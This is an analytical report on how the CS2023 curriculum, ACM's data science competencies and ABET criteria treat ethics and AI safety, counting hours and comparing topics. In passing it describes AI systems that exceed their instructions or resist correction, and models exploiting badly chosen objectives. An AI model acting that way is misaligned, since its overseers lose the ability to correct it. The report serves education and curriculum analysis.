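CS2023 goes into far more detail than ABET about what students should learn on ethics and society. Its knowledge area Society, Ethics, and the Profession has 47 topics that every computer science graduate should know. Five mention AI, and all five concern its effects on people or the environment. None requires students to learn why AI systems fail or how people might lose control of them.

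### Eleven units in 18 hours

The full CS2023 report, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI, 2024), assigns the area 18 CS Core hours and 14 KA Core hours. The 18 hours are 6.7 percent of the CS Core and less than half of a standard 40-hour course.

| Knowledge unit | CS Core hours | KA Core hours |
|---|---|---|
| Social Context | 3 | 2 |
| Professional Ethics | 2 | 2 |
| Diversity, Equity, Inclusion and Accessibility | 2 | 2 |
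| Methods for Ethical Analysis | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties | 2 | 1 |
| Communication | 2 | 1 |
| Security Policies, Laws and Computer Crimes | 2 | 1 |
| Intellectual Property | 1 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 1 | 1 |
| Computing History | 1 | 1 |
| Economies of Computing | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 14 |

Communication and history take three of the 18 hours, which leaves 15 for ethics, law and the effects of computing.

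Social Context has the most hours and is the foundation for the other units. Its CS Core topics include the effects of social media and AI on people's well-being, the use of facial recognition and policing software in public life, and the harm caused by a lack of diversity in computing. Students should also learn to identify the assumptions developers build into a design. For example, a student might notice that a website for claiming benefits assumes every applicant has a smartphone.

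Methods for Ethical Analysis is about how to argue over right and wrong. Its two CS Core hours cover logical fallacies, ethical theories, the influence of culture, and how ethics differs from law and social norms. Applying particular frameworks, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, to a dilemma is KA Core. A graduate may therefore have heard of ethical theories and defended a decision in class without ever using a theory to analyze a hard case.

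Professional Ethics covers the duties of people who build software. Its CS Core topics include codes of ethics, liability for unsafe software, ways to report designs that may break the law, and whether a company should build a product at all. Whistleblowing and the pressure to release products early are KA Core. A student who learned only the CS Core would know how to report a dangerous product, but might not know what to do if managers ignored the report.

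The unit on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility is new and has four hours in total, the same as Professional Ethics. ABET dropped its diversity requirements in February 2025, so accreditation now gives departments little reason to teach this unit.

### How much the area has grown

The recommended time for ethics and society did not change between 2001 and 2013. The 2001 curriculum included 16 core hours on Social and Professional Issues. The 2013 edition renamed the area Social Issues and Professional Practice and split the hours into 11 first-tier and 5 second-tier hours.

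The area's total has doubled since the 2013 edition, from 16 hours to 32, as ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI say, but 14 of the 32 are KA Core hours, which a department may skip. The 2013 edition let departments leave out some second-tier hours, so their students should have received between 11 and 16 hours on ethics and society. Under CS2023 every student should receive at least 18, which is two to seven hours more.

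Five of the 18 hours belong to units that were missing or optional in 2013. Two hours cover diversity and accessibility, two cover security policies and computer crime, and one covers history.

The CS2023 report gives several reasons for the growth. Recent high-profile problems had shown that computer scientists were underprepared for social and ethical issues, and generative AI was adding to those problems. The report also says that many graduates treat ethics as a matter of personal feeling. It notes that departments often expect students to analyze ethical problems without any training in philosophy, though nobody expects them to write a proof by induction before taking discrete mathematics. The comparison is fair, but the recommended hours do little to correct the imbalance, with 55 CS Core hours for mathematics and statistics and two for Methods for Ethical Analysis.

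The area also no longer has a unit on how computer systems harm people. The 2001 curriculum included two core hours on the risks and liabilities of computer-based systems. Its example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors gave patients massive overdoses. CS2023 covers software reliability in other areas, but the ethics area's closest topic, in Professional Ethics, is who is accountable for the correctness, reliability and safety of software.

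In support of its ethics area, the CS2023 report quotes a 2020 article in *Communications of the ACM* by Randy Connolly, who argued that computing should move away from curricula modeled on engineering and adopt the theories and methods of the social sciences. The area accounts for 18 of 270 hours, a much smaller change than Connolly proposed.

The steering committee answered most requests for more hours by saying that the CS Core had to stay small. Writing for the committee, Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computer Science Curricula 2023* that a smaller core leaves departments room to specialize. They add that people should see a department's omission of a topic outside the CS Core as a choice of focus, not as a judgment that the topic lacks value. They also include Society, Ethics, and the Profession in every specialization they describe, which gives departments a reason to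 teach its KA Core hours too.

The area received little formal review. The committee invited eight experts to comment on the May 2022 draft, but Kumar and colleagues list no reviews from them. Three people reviewed the next draft. The committee also took informal comments and surveyed 182 educators about which topics belonged in the CS Core of each area, so the final list doesn't rest on the three reviews alone. But additional outside reviewers might have asked why the unit on ethical analysis, which supports all the others, has only two hours.

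### What every student should learn about AI

These are the five CS Core topics in the area that mention AI:

- the social implications of a highly connected world in which social media, AI and computing are changing quickly (Social Context)
- the impact of applications such as social media and AI on people's well-being and on their physical, emotional and economic safety (Social Context)
- the consequences of using AI, biometric technology and algorithmic decision-making in civic life, and the importance of human agency and oversight (Social Context)
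- the privacy implications of widespread data collection, including by AI (Privacy and Civil Liberties)
- the environmental and social impacts of hardware and software, including the training and use of AI models (Sustainability)

All five concern societal impact. The professional ethics topics don't mention AI, although a teacher could easily apply them to it. For example, a class on liability could discuss who is responsible when a self-driving car hits a cyclist.

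The topic on civic life comes closest to AI safety because it refers to human oversight. A class on this topic would probably discuss, for example, whether a city official should be able to overrule software that ranks applicants for public housing. It could also cover why officials tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong, but the topic doesn't call for that. Nor does it call for any discussion of AI systems that exceed their instructions or resist correction, which is what people who work on AI safety usually mean by loss of control.

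The reference to physical and emotional safety could support a class on a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to harm herself. Students would learn that such products can do serious damage and that their makers should consider this, but they would not have to learn why the chatbot produced those replies or how to test for them before release.

The area's KA Core has six more topics on AI, also mainly about society and law. They include the effect of automation on jobs, the European Union's AI Act and the use of other people's data in large language models. One topic covers the "growth and control" of AI, but it lists AI alongside the internet and data, so "control" probably means who owns or governs the technology.

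Material closer to AI safety appears elsewhere in CS2023. In the Security area, for instance, Kumar and colleagues include repeatable tests and independent validation of machine learning systems, but classify this topic as KA Core.

Most of the wording on AI is recent. ACM's *Society, Ethics and Professionalism (SEP) SIGCSE TS 2022 DRAFT* (2022) predates ChatGPT, and its core topics on social context covered social media, biometrics and algorithmic decision-making but did not mention AI. ACM's *SEP CS Core*, an undated working list, mentions AI in all three of its social context topics. For the final report, the committee added AI to the topics on privacy and sustainability, along with the phrases about safety and human oversight. It also dropped a requirement that every student discuss the trade-offs between two methods of verifying cryptocurrency transactions.

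The committee added AI to these topics without giving them more time. Social Context still has the three core hours it had in the 2022 draft, Privacy and Civil Liberties still has two, and Sustainability still has one. The only hour added for all students between the draft and the final report is for the history of computing.

CS2023 doesn't divide a unit's hours among its topics. If a department split them evenly, the five topics that mention AI would receive about three hours in total, and those hours would also have to cover social media, surveillance, data centers and electronic waste. A department could spend more of the time on AI, and many probably will, but it would have to spend less on other topics.

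### Ethics units in other knowledge areas

The steering committee also tried to put a separate unit on society, ethics and the profession into every other knowledge area. Kumar and colleagues say that computer science can no longer treat these issues as incidental, and they want teachers to raise them in technical courses. Twelve of the other 16 areas have such a unit:

- Artificial Intelligence, where the unit covers applications and societal impact
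- Algorithmic Foundations
- Architecture and Organization, where the unit is about sustainability
- Data Management
- Foundations of Programming Languages
- Graphics and Interactive Techniques
- Human-Computer Interaction
- Operating Systems
- Software Development Fundamentals
- Security
- Systems Fundamentals
- Specialized Platform Development, which has separate units for mobile, web, game, robotics and interactive platforms

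The four areas without one are Mathematical and Statistical Foundations, Networking and Communication, Parallel and Distributed Computing, and Software Engineering. Mathematics might not need one. Software Engineering is a stranger omission, because students learn there how to test products before release, and the chapter on the ethics area lists software engineering first among the courses that suit ethical discussion.

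The units vary a good deal. The one in Graphics covers deepfakes, misleading charts and software that misidentifies people because of their skin color. The one in Systems Fundamentals has three short topics on intellectual property, software licenses and computer crime. Both consist entirely of KA Core topics, so a department that doesn't specialize in graphics or systems can leave them out.

In most cases, the ethics units in other knowledge areas are not supposed to add teaching time. Kumar and colleagues say they set core hours for ethics only in the Society, Ethics, and the Profession area so that each department can decide how to spread those hours across its courses. The hours tables for Human-Computer Interaction and Systems Fundamentals accordingly give their ethics units no hours of their own. But the Security table gives its ethics unit one CS Core hour and two KA Core hours of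 its own, and the unit draws on four more from the ethics area.

Under the general rule, an hour on deepfakes in a graphics course counts toward the 18 hours. The extra units therefore give teachers more places to discuss ethics without increasing the total hours students spend on it. They may still improve the teaching, since a student is more likely to see why deepfakes matter while learning to edit images than in a separate lecture two years later.

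### One course, many courses or both

The CS2023 report strongly discourages departments from teaching ethics only in a single separate course, which it calls a "last resort". Limiting ethics to one course could give students the false idea that technical work has no ethical side, and teaching it late could suggest that ethics matters only for advanced systems. The report recommends starting in the first year and using examples that fit naturally into each course, such as data mining in a database class.

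The authors make an exception for Methods for Ethical Analysis, which they think is hard to fit into a technical course. They suggest covering it in a first-year course, a seminar or independent study online. They admit that most computing teachers are not moral philosophers and say departments should think carefully about who teaches this material.

ACM's 2022 draft recommended one required ethics course plus ethics material in technical courses. The final report still favors a combination but gives more weight to the technical courses and treats a separate course as a useful addition. For departments that want one, it outlines an 18-hour version covering the CS Core and a 32-hour version covering everything.

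Doore, Trim and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing*, recommend that departments do both. Their paper was part of the CS2023 project, and two of its six authors served on the committee for the ethics area, so it is better read as a guide to the recommendations than as an independent test of them. They describe five approaches, roughly in order of the work involved:

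1. an ordinary programming assignment with a realistic social setting
2. a self-contained lesson, perhaps with a guest teacher from philosophy or the social sciences
3. a lesson built around material that the course has already covered
4. a theme, such as access to high-speed internet, that runs through a whole course
5. a separate course on responsible computing

One example assignment, from a first programming course at Bucknell University, teaches conditionals, the "if" statements that let a program choose between actions. Each student writes a program that scores classmates to decide who gets priority for campus housing. A student might award points for seniority and for living far away, then realize that her program ranks a local first-year student with an unsafe home last. The class considers how different scoring rules help or harm different groups.

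A department could use this assignment to teach part of the CS Core topic on civic life, which includes algorithms that distribute resources. It takes little extra time because students have to practice conditionals anyway. The assignment teaches students that a rule can be unfair, but its program follows only the rules its author wrote. Students would need a different assignment to learn how a trained model can pick up a rule that nobody wrote or wanted.

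Doore and colleagues warn that students ignore the ethical side of such assignments if teachers grade only the code. They recommend also asking for a short essay in which students explain their design choices and the likely effects on society.

CS2023 also describes how a student might return to the same subject over several years. In her first programming course, she could learn to check where a dataset came from. She could then spend a few weeks of a separate ethics course on how people collect data and how developers test, monitor and audit the models they train on it. In her final project, she would apply all of this to a system of her own. The ethics course in this example includes more AI safety than anything in the ethics area's CS Core, which suggests that a department that wanted to teach AI safety could easily make room for some.

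Many departments have not got that far. Doore and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 500 US computer science programs in which 45 percent required a course on ethics and society from the computer science department, and another 7 percent required one on technology from the philosophy department. They also cite interviews that Colleen Greer and Marty Wolf held with department chairs and faculty about moving ethics into technical courses. Faculty often left ethics out because they felt they lacked expertise, time or suitable materials. When asked why their departments did not spend more on training staff to teach it, interviewees often deferred to outside authorities, including ABET. If that attitude is common, many departments will wait for an accreditor to demand more before they act on CS2023's advice.

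## AI safety in the artificial intelligence area of CS2023

The Artificial Intelligence area of CS2023 is where students are most likely to learn why AI systems fail, but it has no unit on safety or alignment, and its chapter does not contain the words "safety", "robust" or "alignment". The area requires some material that a teacher could use for AI safety, mainly on evaluating models and on the shortcomings of generative AI. Most of the topics more closely related to AI safety are electives.

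### Sixteen hours of AI

CS2023, the model curriculum from ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI, gives its artificial intelligence area 12 CS Core hours and 18 KA Core hours. Another four CS Core hours on AI count toward other areas, with three on basic search methods under Algorithmic Foundations and one on probability under Mathematical and Statistical Foundations.

| Knowledge unit | CS Core hours | KA Core hours |
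|---|---|---|
| Fundamental Issues | 2 | 1 |
| Search | 2, plus 3 under algorithms | 6 |
| Fundamental Knowledge Representation and Reasoning | 1, plus 1 under mathematics | 2 |
| Machine Learning | 4 | 6 |
| Applications and Societal Impact | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12, plus 4 | 18 |

Seven more units have no core hours, so a department can skip all of them: logic, probability, planning, agents, natural language processing, robotics and computer vision.

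CS2023 gives Applications and Societal Impact three CS Core hours, or 1.1 percent of the 270-hour core. In that time students must study at least one application of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and get an overview of image generators and large language models. They must also cover six aspects of AI's impact: ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human autonomy and oversight, and sustainability. A teacher who spent one hour on applications, one on the overview and one divided evenly among the six aspects would have ten minutes for human autonomy and oversight.

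Even this is an advance on the 2013 curriculum, which had no hours for the applications or societal impact of AI, according to Eaton and Epstein's *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* (2024). Eric Eaton chaired the subcommittee that wrote the AI chapter, and he and Susan Epstein represented AAAI on the CS2023 task force.

### Safety topics in the AI chapter

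The table takes the main subjects of AI safety and gives the nearest wording in the chapter for each.

| Safety topic | Nearest wording | Level | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "what a model is doing, where its pitfalls/shortcomings are" | CS Core | Close, but with no mention of dangerous behavior |
| Failures of generative models | "failure modes of current deep generative models" | Learning outcome with no stated level | Close |
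| Robustness | "Estimation of test performance on held-out data" | CS Core | Partial, since held-out data usually resemble the training data |
| Robustness | "Adversarial training and generative adversarial networks" | Non-core | Close, for one technique |
| Interpretability | "Trust/explainability" | CS Core and KA Core | Partial, as a social issue without methods |
| Interpretability | "Explainable / interpretable machine learning" | Non-core | Close |
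| Human oversight | "Human autonomy and oversight/regulations/legal requirements" | CS Core and KA Core | Partial, as one item in a list of impacts |
| Human oversight | "Human oversight and control" | Non-core | Close, but only for robots |
| Misspecified objectives | "How to deal with underspecified or ill-posed problems" | CS Core and KA Core | Partial |
| Misspecified objectives | "Learning from demonstration and inverse RL" | Non-core | Close, for one technique |
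| Misuse | "security", in a list of AI's impacts | KA Core | Distant |
| Misuse | "Autonomous weapons and ethics" | Non-core | Partial, for one use |
| Autonomous agents | "Autonomous, semi-autonomous, mixed-initiative autonomy" | CS Core | Distant, since it describes agents but not their risks |
| Catastrophic risk | "unintended consequences" of machine learning | CS Core | Distant |

The CS Core is strongest on evaluation, where it requires skills that anyone testing AI systems for safety needs. Students must learn to keep training, validation and test data separate, measure a classifier's performance and understand its limitations. One learning outcome is to explain how a flawed evaluation can produce misleading results.

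The CS Core topics on evaluation don't cover robustness. Suppose a student trains a model to find cracks in bridges from drone photographs taken in summer. She sets aside a fifth of the photographs for testing and gets 95 percent accuracy. She has followed the CS Core's advice on evaluation, but in January the model mistakes lines of ice for cracks. To catch this earlier, she would have had to test the model on photographs unlike those in her collection, and no CS Core topic requires that.

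According to the chapter's introduction, studying AI prepares students to evaluate their solutions for "performance" and "broader societal impact". The bridge model could pass both evaluations, because it did well on its test set and few people object to inspecting bridges. AI safety deals largely with failures like the bridge model's, which ordinary performance tests miss and discussions of social impact may not cover.

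The elective on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it, covers a different part of robustness. The chapter lists adversarial training with generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, so a teacher might cover only the networks.

Students are more likely to learn about AI failures in the overview of generative models. The CS Core requires the overview to include the shortcomings of language models, and a class could easily cover invented facts or dangerous advice. But the topic is only a "high-level overview", and how language models work is KA Core, so a student could learn that chatbots invent court cases without learning why.

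The CS Core also covers explainability without its technical methods. Students might debate whether a bank should explain why its software refused a loan, but LIME and Shapley values, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's decision, are non-core.

The topic on underspecified problems is probably the best place in the CS Core to teach about misspecified objectives. For example, a supermarket might ask for an AI system to "reduce waste". A student could decide that the system should minimize the amount of food thrown away, and it would then order almost no food. Students might not notice the mistake if they only discussed how to define the problem, but if they ran the system, they would see the shelves empty and understand why a measurable goal can differ from what people want.

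The KA Core adds objective functions, which are the quantities a model learns to maximize or minimize, and an overview of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It still doesn't include discussion of what happens when the objective is wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of six elective items on reinforcement learning, is a partial remedy because the system infers the goal from people's behavior. In the supermarket, it might infer from a manager's past orders that she cares about full shelves as well as waste.

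CS2023 has a similar gap on autonomous agents. It expects every student to learn that agents can pursue goals, maximize utility and act with different degrees of autonomy, but no topic deals with an agent that exceeds its instructions. The chapter addresses control most plainly in the robotics unit, where the electives include human oversight, liability and autonomous weapons. A student who builds a software agent with access to a company's bank account could miss these topics because they are taught under robotics.

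The chapter has no topic on deliberate misuse in general or on catastrophic risk. Fake photographs and videos of real people appear in its introduction but not in its list of topics. A teacher could discuss misuse or catastrophic risk under "unintended consequences" or the overview of societal impact, but a student could complete every required topic without hearing about either.

### "Safety" in other knowledge areas

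Elsewhere in CS2023, the word "safety" generally has an older meaning. In Foundations of Programming Languages it has two technical senses, both in the CS Core. Type safety prevents operations on the wrong kind of data, such as multiplying a name by three. In parallel programming, a safety property guarantees that something bad never happens, such as two processes changing the same bank balance at once and losing a deposit.

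The second sense is close to AI safety, but it's hard to apply to a trained model. A programmer can define a lost deposit exactly and sometimes prove that her program never causes one, but she can't define a harmful chatbot reply as precisely.

The chapters on algorithms, computer architecture and data management contain none of the three words. The ethics area mentions people's safety and accountability for safe software. The Security area's closest topic to AI safety, on validating machine learning systems, is KA Core.

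### What reviewers asked for

ACM published logs of the main comments on three drafts of the AI chapter, with the subcommittee's answers. The logs include no requests for AI safety, robustness or alignment by name, but several for related material.

One reviewer of the first draft wanted the introductory unit to cover cooperative AI, the study of how AI agents can work well with one another and with people. The reviewer cited a 2020 paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and suggested that students explain why collaboration is essential to future AI systems. The subcommittee answered in ACM's *Version Alpha Revision Report* that the introduction was a broad overview and that collaboration belonged in other units. In the final version, collaborating agents are an elective topic. The subcommittee accepted a request to add inverse reinforcement learning, also as an elective.

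ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* records that reviewers of the second draft asked for separate units on ethics, human-centered AI and deep learning. One proposed a core of 18 units, with two each on the ethical implications of AI, human-centered AI, and applications and societal impact. Another suggested taking units from search to make room for ethics. The subcommittee replied that it needed the hours for search and that the Applications and Societal Impact unit already included ethics. It did expand the material on machine learning and deep learning and give them more hours.

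In October 2023, the subcommittee invited AAAI's members to comment on a near-final draft. One wrote that the chapter was very good but needed more emphasis on ethics, and another wanted more on how generative models work. According to ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report*, the subcommittee answered both by raising Applications and Societal Impact from two hours to three at each required level. The added hour is meant to address both requests, but a teacher could spend all of it on how language models work.

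Another member called the draft "archaic" and said its students could not get jobs in AI. The member wanted more deep learning, a firm grounding in experimental design, and material on detecting bias and on MLOps. The subcommittee replied that the core was a minimal set and that students heading for AI careers would take electives. As a result, the AI chapter omits monitoring a model after release, although ABET's draft criteria for AI degrees now mention MLOps. Even the KA Core covers deep feed-forward and convolutional networks with "intuition only, no mathematics", which gives students little preparation for technical work on interpretability.

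The subcommittee accepted small additions more readily. When a commenter pointed out that the unit on agents didn't mention ethics, it added ethical issues to the unit. When a commenter complained that the robotics unit left out "HUGE ethical issues", it added a heading on applications and ethics, which in the final version contains the items on oversight and autonomous weapons. When a commenter asked for the machine learning unit to cover "oversimplification", the subcommittee wasn't sure what that meant and added explainability instead.

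This record suggests that a specific request for a topic on AI safety might well have succeeded, at least in getting it added as an elective. Someone may have made such a request, since the logs leave out minor comments. But the subcommittee doesn't appear to have considered AI safety at length and then rejected it.

A commenter objected that the learning outcome on failure modes of generative models made ethics seem irrelevant. The subcommittee answered that it hoped students would identify ethical and social implications "even without being explicitly prompted to do so". Some students will, but the chapter relies on teachers to prompt the others.

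### The committee's reasons

Eaton and Epstein explain that the subcommittee kept ethics with applications because a separate unit might encourage departments to confine ethics to its own class sessions. They also argue that the same technique raises different issues in different settings. For instance, a language model that writes video game dialogue calls for a different discussion from one that summarizes legal texts for a trial defense.

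This argument works well for ethics but less well for AI safety. Both of those language models may invent facts for the same reasons, although an invented fact is harmless in the game and could send someone to prison in the trial. A student who learned why this happens and how to test for it could use that knowledge in either setting. The subcommittee could also have covered safety without a separate unit, by adding unfamiliar data and badly chosen objectives to the machine learning unit, where it had already put bias and privacy.

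The subcommittee also had to keep the core small, although large departments and industry wanted more required hours. Eaton and Epstein call the result "one-size-fits-none", though they believe every department can achieve it. An hour on AI safety would have added only about 0.4 percent to the CS Core, but advocates of many other subjects could say the same about theirs. The subcommittee added an hour for ethics and generative models late in the process, so the limit was somewhat flexible.

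The third difficulty was the speed of change in AI. Language models came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the last, and the subcommittee tried to concentrate on essential ideas that would stay relevant for ten years. Some safety topics would meet that test, because models failed on unfamiliar data and exploited badly chosen objectives long before ChatGPT, and later systems will probably do so too. Particular methods for testing chatbots might become outdated sooner, as some of the chapter's examples already have, including Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed in February 2024.

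CS2023 also says it is "imperative" that teachers follow advances in AI and consider whether to teach them. A lecturer who considers AI safety is therefore following this advice whether or not she adds it to her course.

### Fitting AI safety into the sample course

CS2023 suggests a 38-hour AI course with four hours (10.5 percent) on applications and societal impact, and recommends spreading those hours through the course. Its sample machine learning course has four of its 44 hours on the subject, and its robotics course has three of 42.

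The sample course gives Applications and Societal Impact four hours, but CS2023 calls for six across the CS Core and KA Core. The course also gives Search nine hours instead of 11. Both gaps equal the time the subcommittee added in October 2023, so the subcommittee probably raised the hours and forgot to update the course.

A teacher could still fit a fair amount of AI safety into the 38 hours by choosing exercises that also teach the required material:

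| Part of the course | Hours in the course | Possible exercise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 4 | Find what is missing from a cleaning robot's goal of leaving no visible dirt | 30 minutes |
| Search | 9 | Run a route planner that counts only distance, then add a cost for passing schools | 30 minutes |
| Knowledge representation | 4 | None | 0 |
| Machine learning | 12 | Test a classifier on data from a new source and find out why it fails | 90 minutes |
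| Probability | 5 | Decide how uncertain a model must be before it refers a case to a person | 30 minutes |
| Applications and societal impact | 4 | Look for harmful replies from a language model, then design human checks for a product that uses it | 2 hours |

These exercises take five hours, or about 13 percent of the course. The first three take little time from other topics, because students have to learn about agents, search and evaluation anyway. The last takes half the time set aside for applications and societal impact, which leaves two hours for an application, fairness, privacy and sustainability. A teacher who wanted more time for these topics could halve the last exercise and still spend four hours on AI safety.

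This plan depends on the department having an AI course that students take. Eaton and Epstein think many departments will find it more realistic to divide the CS Core topics among existing required courses, with search in data structures, probability in mathematics and machine learning in a senior project. A small department would then not need to create a new course, but AI safety would be easier to miss, because each lecturer could reasonably assume that a colleague was covering human oversight.

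### Later proposals to extend CS2023

Several groups have since suggested ways to update computer science teaching for generative AI. The most direct proposal to extend CS2023 is *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era*, a June 2026 white paper from two workshops that the National University of Singapore and Google organized. Thirty academics and industry practitioners attended the first in November 2025, and 60 students and recent graduates attended the second in January 2026.

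Participants in the first workshop compared AI coding tools to junior engineers who write working code quickly but often make poor decisions about design and security. They wanted graduates to be able to check such code across a "verification spectrum". This ranges from informal checks, in which a person reads and tests the code, through automated tools that look for errors without running the program, to formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

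The white paper presents this spectrum as a skill that CS2023 "does not explicitly foreground", though CS2023 covers parts of it. Type systems, which catch some errors automatically, have three CS Core hours, and every student should learn a basic way of proving an algorithm correct. But the formal methods that ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI added to the programming languages area are all non-core.

The white paper cites two studies of AI coding tools, both of which support more teaching on verification. In a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers took 19 percent longer to finish real tasks with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. In a study by He and colleagues, open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, sped up for a while but had lasting increases in code complexity and in warnings from automated checks.

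These findings concern code that AI tools write, and checking such code is only partly an AI safety skill. A student could prove that an AI-written sorting program always puts names in order, because she can specify what "in order" means. Nobody has a complete specification of what a crack looks like in a photograph, so she couldn't prove that the bridge model always finds cracks and would need to test it in many conditions and keep monitoring it in use.

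The white paper comes closer to AI safety when it discusses software with AI components. Such software may not always produce the same output from the same input, and the data it encounters may change after release, so it may need to be tested again. According to the white paper, undergraduate degrees typically don't teach students to evaluate and maintain this kind of software, even in electives.

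For ethics and responsible AI, participants proposed a "breadcrumb" strategy of small exercises in many courses, each building on earlier ones. For example, an algorithms assignment might include a question about who would be harmed by a wrong answer. CS2023 gives similar advice on teaching ethics. The strategy would work for AI safety only if someone made sure that the exercises together taught students more than a series of reminders would.

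The white paper also lists related efforts. The Computing Research Association, a North American group of computing departments and research laboratories, held 32 roundtables with more than 200 experts for a September 2025 report on expanding AI teaching in the United States. An ACM task force has documented ways to teach programming with generative AI, and a consortium led from the University of California San Diego offers courses that use it. As the white paper describes them, these efforts aim to expand AI teaching or to use AI in teaching, and none focuses on making AI systems safe.

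The workshop proposals are still untested. The organizers acknowledge that participants chose to attend and were probably already interested in AI and education, and that the findings are opinions about what might work. They also note that participants in both workshops called for "verification" without clearly separating informal checks from formal ones. If ACM added the word to its next curriculum without defining it, departments could interpret it as anything from a course on mathematical proof to an hour of code review.

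## Guidelines for data science and AI degrees

ACM's guidelines for data science degrees are older than CS2023 but go into more detail on how models fail and whom they harm. The guidelines for AI degrees that have appeared since 2025 are much shorter. They include ethics for all students but leave security optional and do not mention testing models for safety.

### ACM's competencies for data science

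Data science combines computing, statistics and knowledge of a field such as medicine to draw useful conclusions from data. In August 2017, ACM set up a task force to define what computing should contribute to a data science degree. Its final report, Danyluk and Leidig's *Computing Competencies for Undergraduate Data Science Curricula* (2021), appeared in January 2021. The second draft, ACM's *Computing Competencies for Undergraduate Data Science Curricula* (2019), sets out the competencies in detail, though the task force may have changed some of them before the final report.

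The draft has 11 knowledge areas:

- Analysis and Presentation
- Artificial Intelligence
- Big Data Systems
- Computing and Computer Fundamentals
- Data Acquisition, Management, and Governance
- Data Mining
- Data Privacy, Security, Integrity, and Analysis for Security
- Machine Learning
- Professionalism
- Programming, Data Structures, and Algorithms
- Software Development and Maintenance

Each area consists of knowledge, skills and dispositions. ACM ranks every item as Tier 1, Tier 2 or elective. All graduates should master the Tier 1 items and a majority of the Tier 2 items. These ranks are much like the levels in CS2023, but they have no minimum hours.

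Privacy, security and integrity share one knowledge area. Integrity means keeping data accurate and complete from collection to use. Every graduate should know the common threats to it, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Privacy appears again under data governance and under Professionalism, which also covers ethics, law, intellectual property, teamwork and automation. The task force wanted ethics to underpin the whole program rather than be confined to Professionalism.

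### Competencies on harm from models

The Machine Learning area covers harm most directly. Students should know about bias in data and algorithms and evaluate the possible good and bad effects of decisions based on a model's conclusions. In Tier 1, they learn why evaluation must be robust, and they accept a duty to report results fairly. For example, a student comparing two models for a client should tell the client if the more accurate one is also much harder to explain.

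ACM put its most technical material on model failure in the security area, under "machine learning robustness and explainability", and ranked all of it Tier 1. Students learn several ways to fool a model. One is the fast gradient sign method, in which an attacker works out how a small change in each input value would affect the model's error, then shifts every value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. The model can mislabel a photograph altered this way even when it looks the same to a person.

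Students then use adversarial training to make a model harder to fool and methods such as LIME to explain its decisions. ACM also wants them to "always consider robustness and vulnerability", not just accuracy, when they train a model. In CS2023, adversarial training and LIME are electives.

This material has two weaknesses as teaching on AI safety. Its examples are mostly about detecting malicious software, so a department might teach robustness only as a defense against attackers. It is also very ambitious for Tier 1, and a department with one lecturer in security might leave most of it out.

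### From ACM's draft to ABET's criteria

ABET drew on a model curriculum when it wrote its data science criteria. *Establishing ABET Accreditation Criteria for Data Science* (Blair, Jones et al., 2021) lists ACM's December 2019 draft among the seven sources that the criteria subcommittee used. Paul Leidig, who co-chaired ACM's task force, co-wrote the paper.

ABET's criteria included very little of ACM's detail. ABET had asked the subcommittee for criteria that would suit many kinds of program, stay appropriate for years and not be burdensome to assess. The subcommittee collected a long list of possible topics and cut it to a few broad ones. The draft that ABET released for comment in July 2020 covered developing and deploying models but did not mention robustness, fairness or ethics.

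Blair and colleagues explain that program criteria don't repeat topics from the general criteria. The subcommittee expected departments to cover the ethical and legal effects of data science under the general topic on local and global impacts. ABET later moved away from this approach, as its current criteria show:

| Subject | Draft of July 2020 | Criteria for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Data acquisition | Data acquisition and representativeness |
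| Ethics | No separate topic | Data ethics, including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness |
| Governance | Privacy, governance and stewardship | Governance, including privacy, security and stewardship |
| Presenting results | Visualization | Visualization and communication of what the data show |

ABET now requires at least 45 semester credit hours of data science, or about 15 courses. Data ethics and governance are among the concepts that "span and are applied to the data science lifecycle", which runs from collecting data to deploying a model and presenting results. An evaluator could therefore ask how students apply ethics at different stages, and a single final-year lecture would be weak evidence that they do.

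Legitimate use concerns whether someone may use data for a given purpose. For example, a supermarket might lawfully hold its customers' shopping records but have no right to sell them to a health insurer.

Algorithmic fairness has several definitions, which can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for loans, and 60 people in the first town and 40 in the second would repay. A model that predicts every case correctly approves 60 applicants in the first town and 40 in the second. Its error rates are equal across the towns but its approval rates are not, so it meets one definition of fairness and fails another. ABET doesn't choose between these definitions, but departments still have to teach the subject.

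The outcome for data science students is less demanding. They must be able to use what they learn to "satisfy stakeholders' needs", but ABET does not define a stakeholder. A student who builds a tenant-screening model could treat the landlord as the only stakeholder, although the tenants have more to lose. Her program must also assess the general outcome on ethical judgment, but it could use a different case to do so.

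### Why the data science criteria name fairness

Neither ABET nor CSAB seems to have explained why the data science criteria mention fairness while the AI criteria require only "secure, ethical, and responsible AI". Blair and colleagues wrote their paper before ABET added the fairness wording, so they give no reason for it.

The main reason is probably the difference in subject matter. Data science criteria follow data through stages, and many fairness problems begin at a particular stage, such as when a hospital collects few records from rural patients. AI degrees also cover search, planning and reasoning, and their graduates may build anything from hiring software to warehouse robots. A broad phrase covers all of these, whereas a list of specific harms would be long and might soon look dated.

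CSAB leads on both sets of criteria and was probably aware of the fairness wording when it drafted the AI criteria. Both sets call for advanced topics and an application area, and they list almost the same mathematical subjects. CSAB may have thought that "responsible AI" included fairness.

Politics could also have played a part. CSAB released its AI draft in October 2025, eight months after ABET removed its diversity requirements, and a cautious committee might have avoided the word "fairness". But ABET has kept "algorithmic fairness" in its data science criteria, so it evidently didn't think it had to remove that phrase.

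An ABET evaluator could fault a data science program for leaving out fairness, but an AI program that did the same would probably pass.

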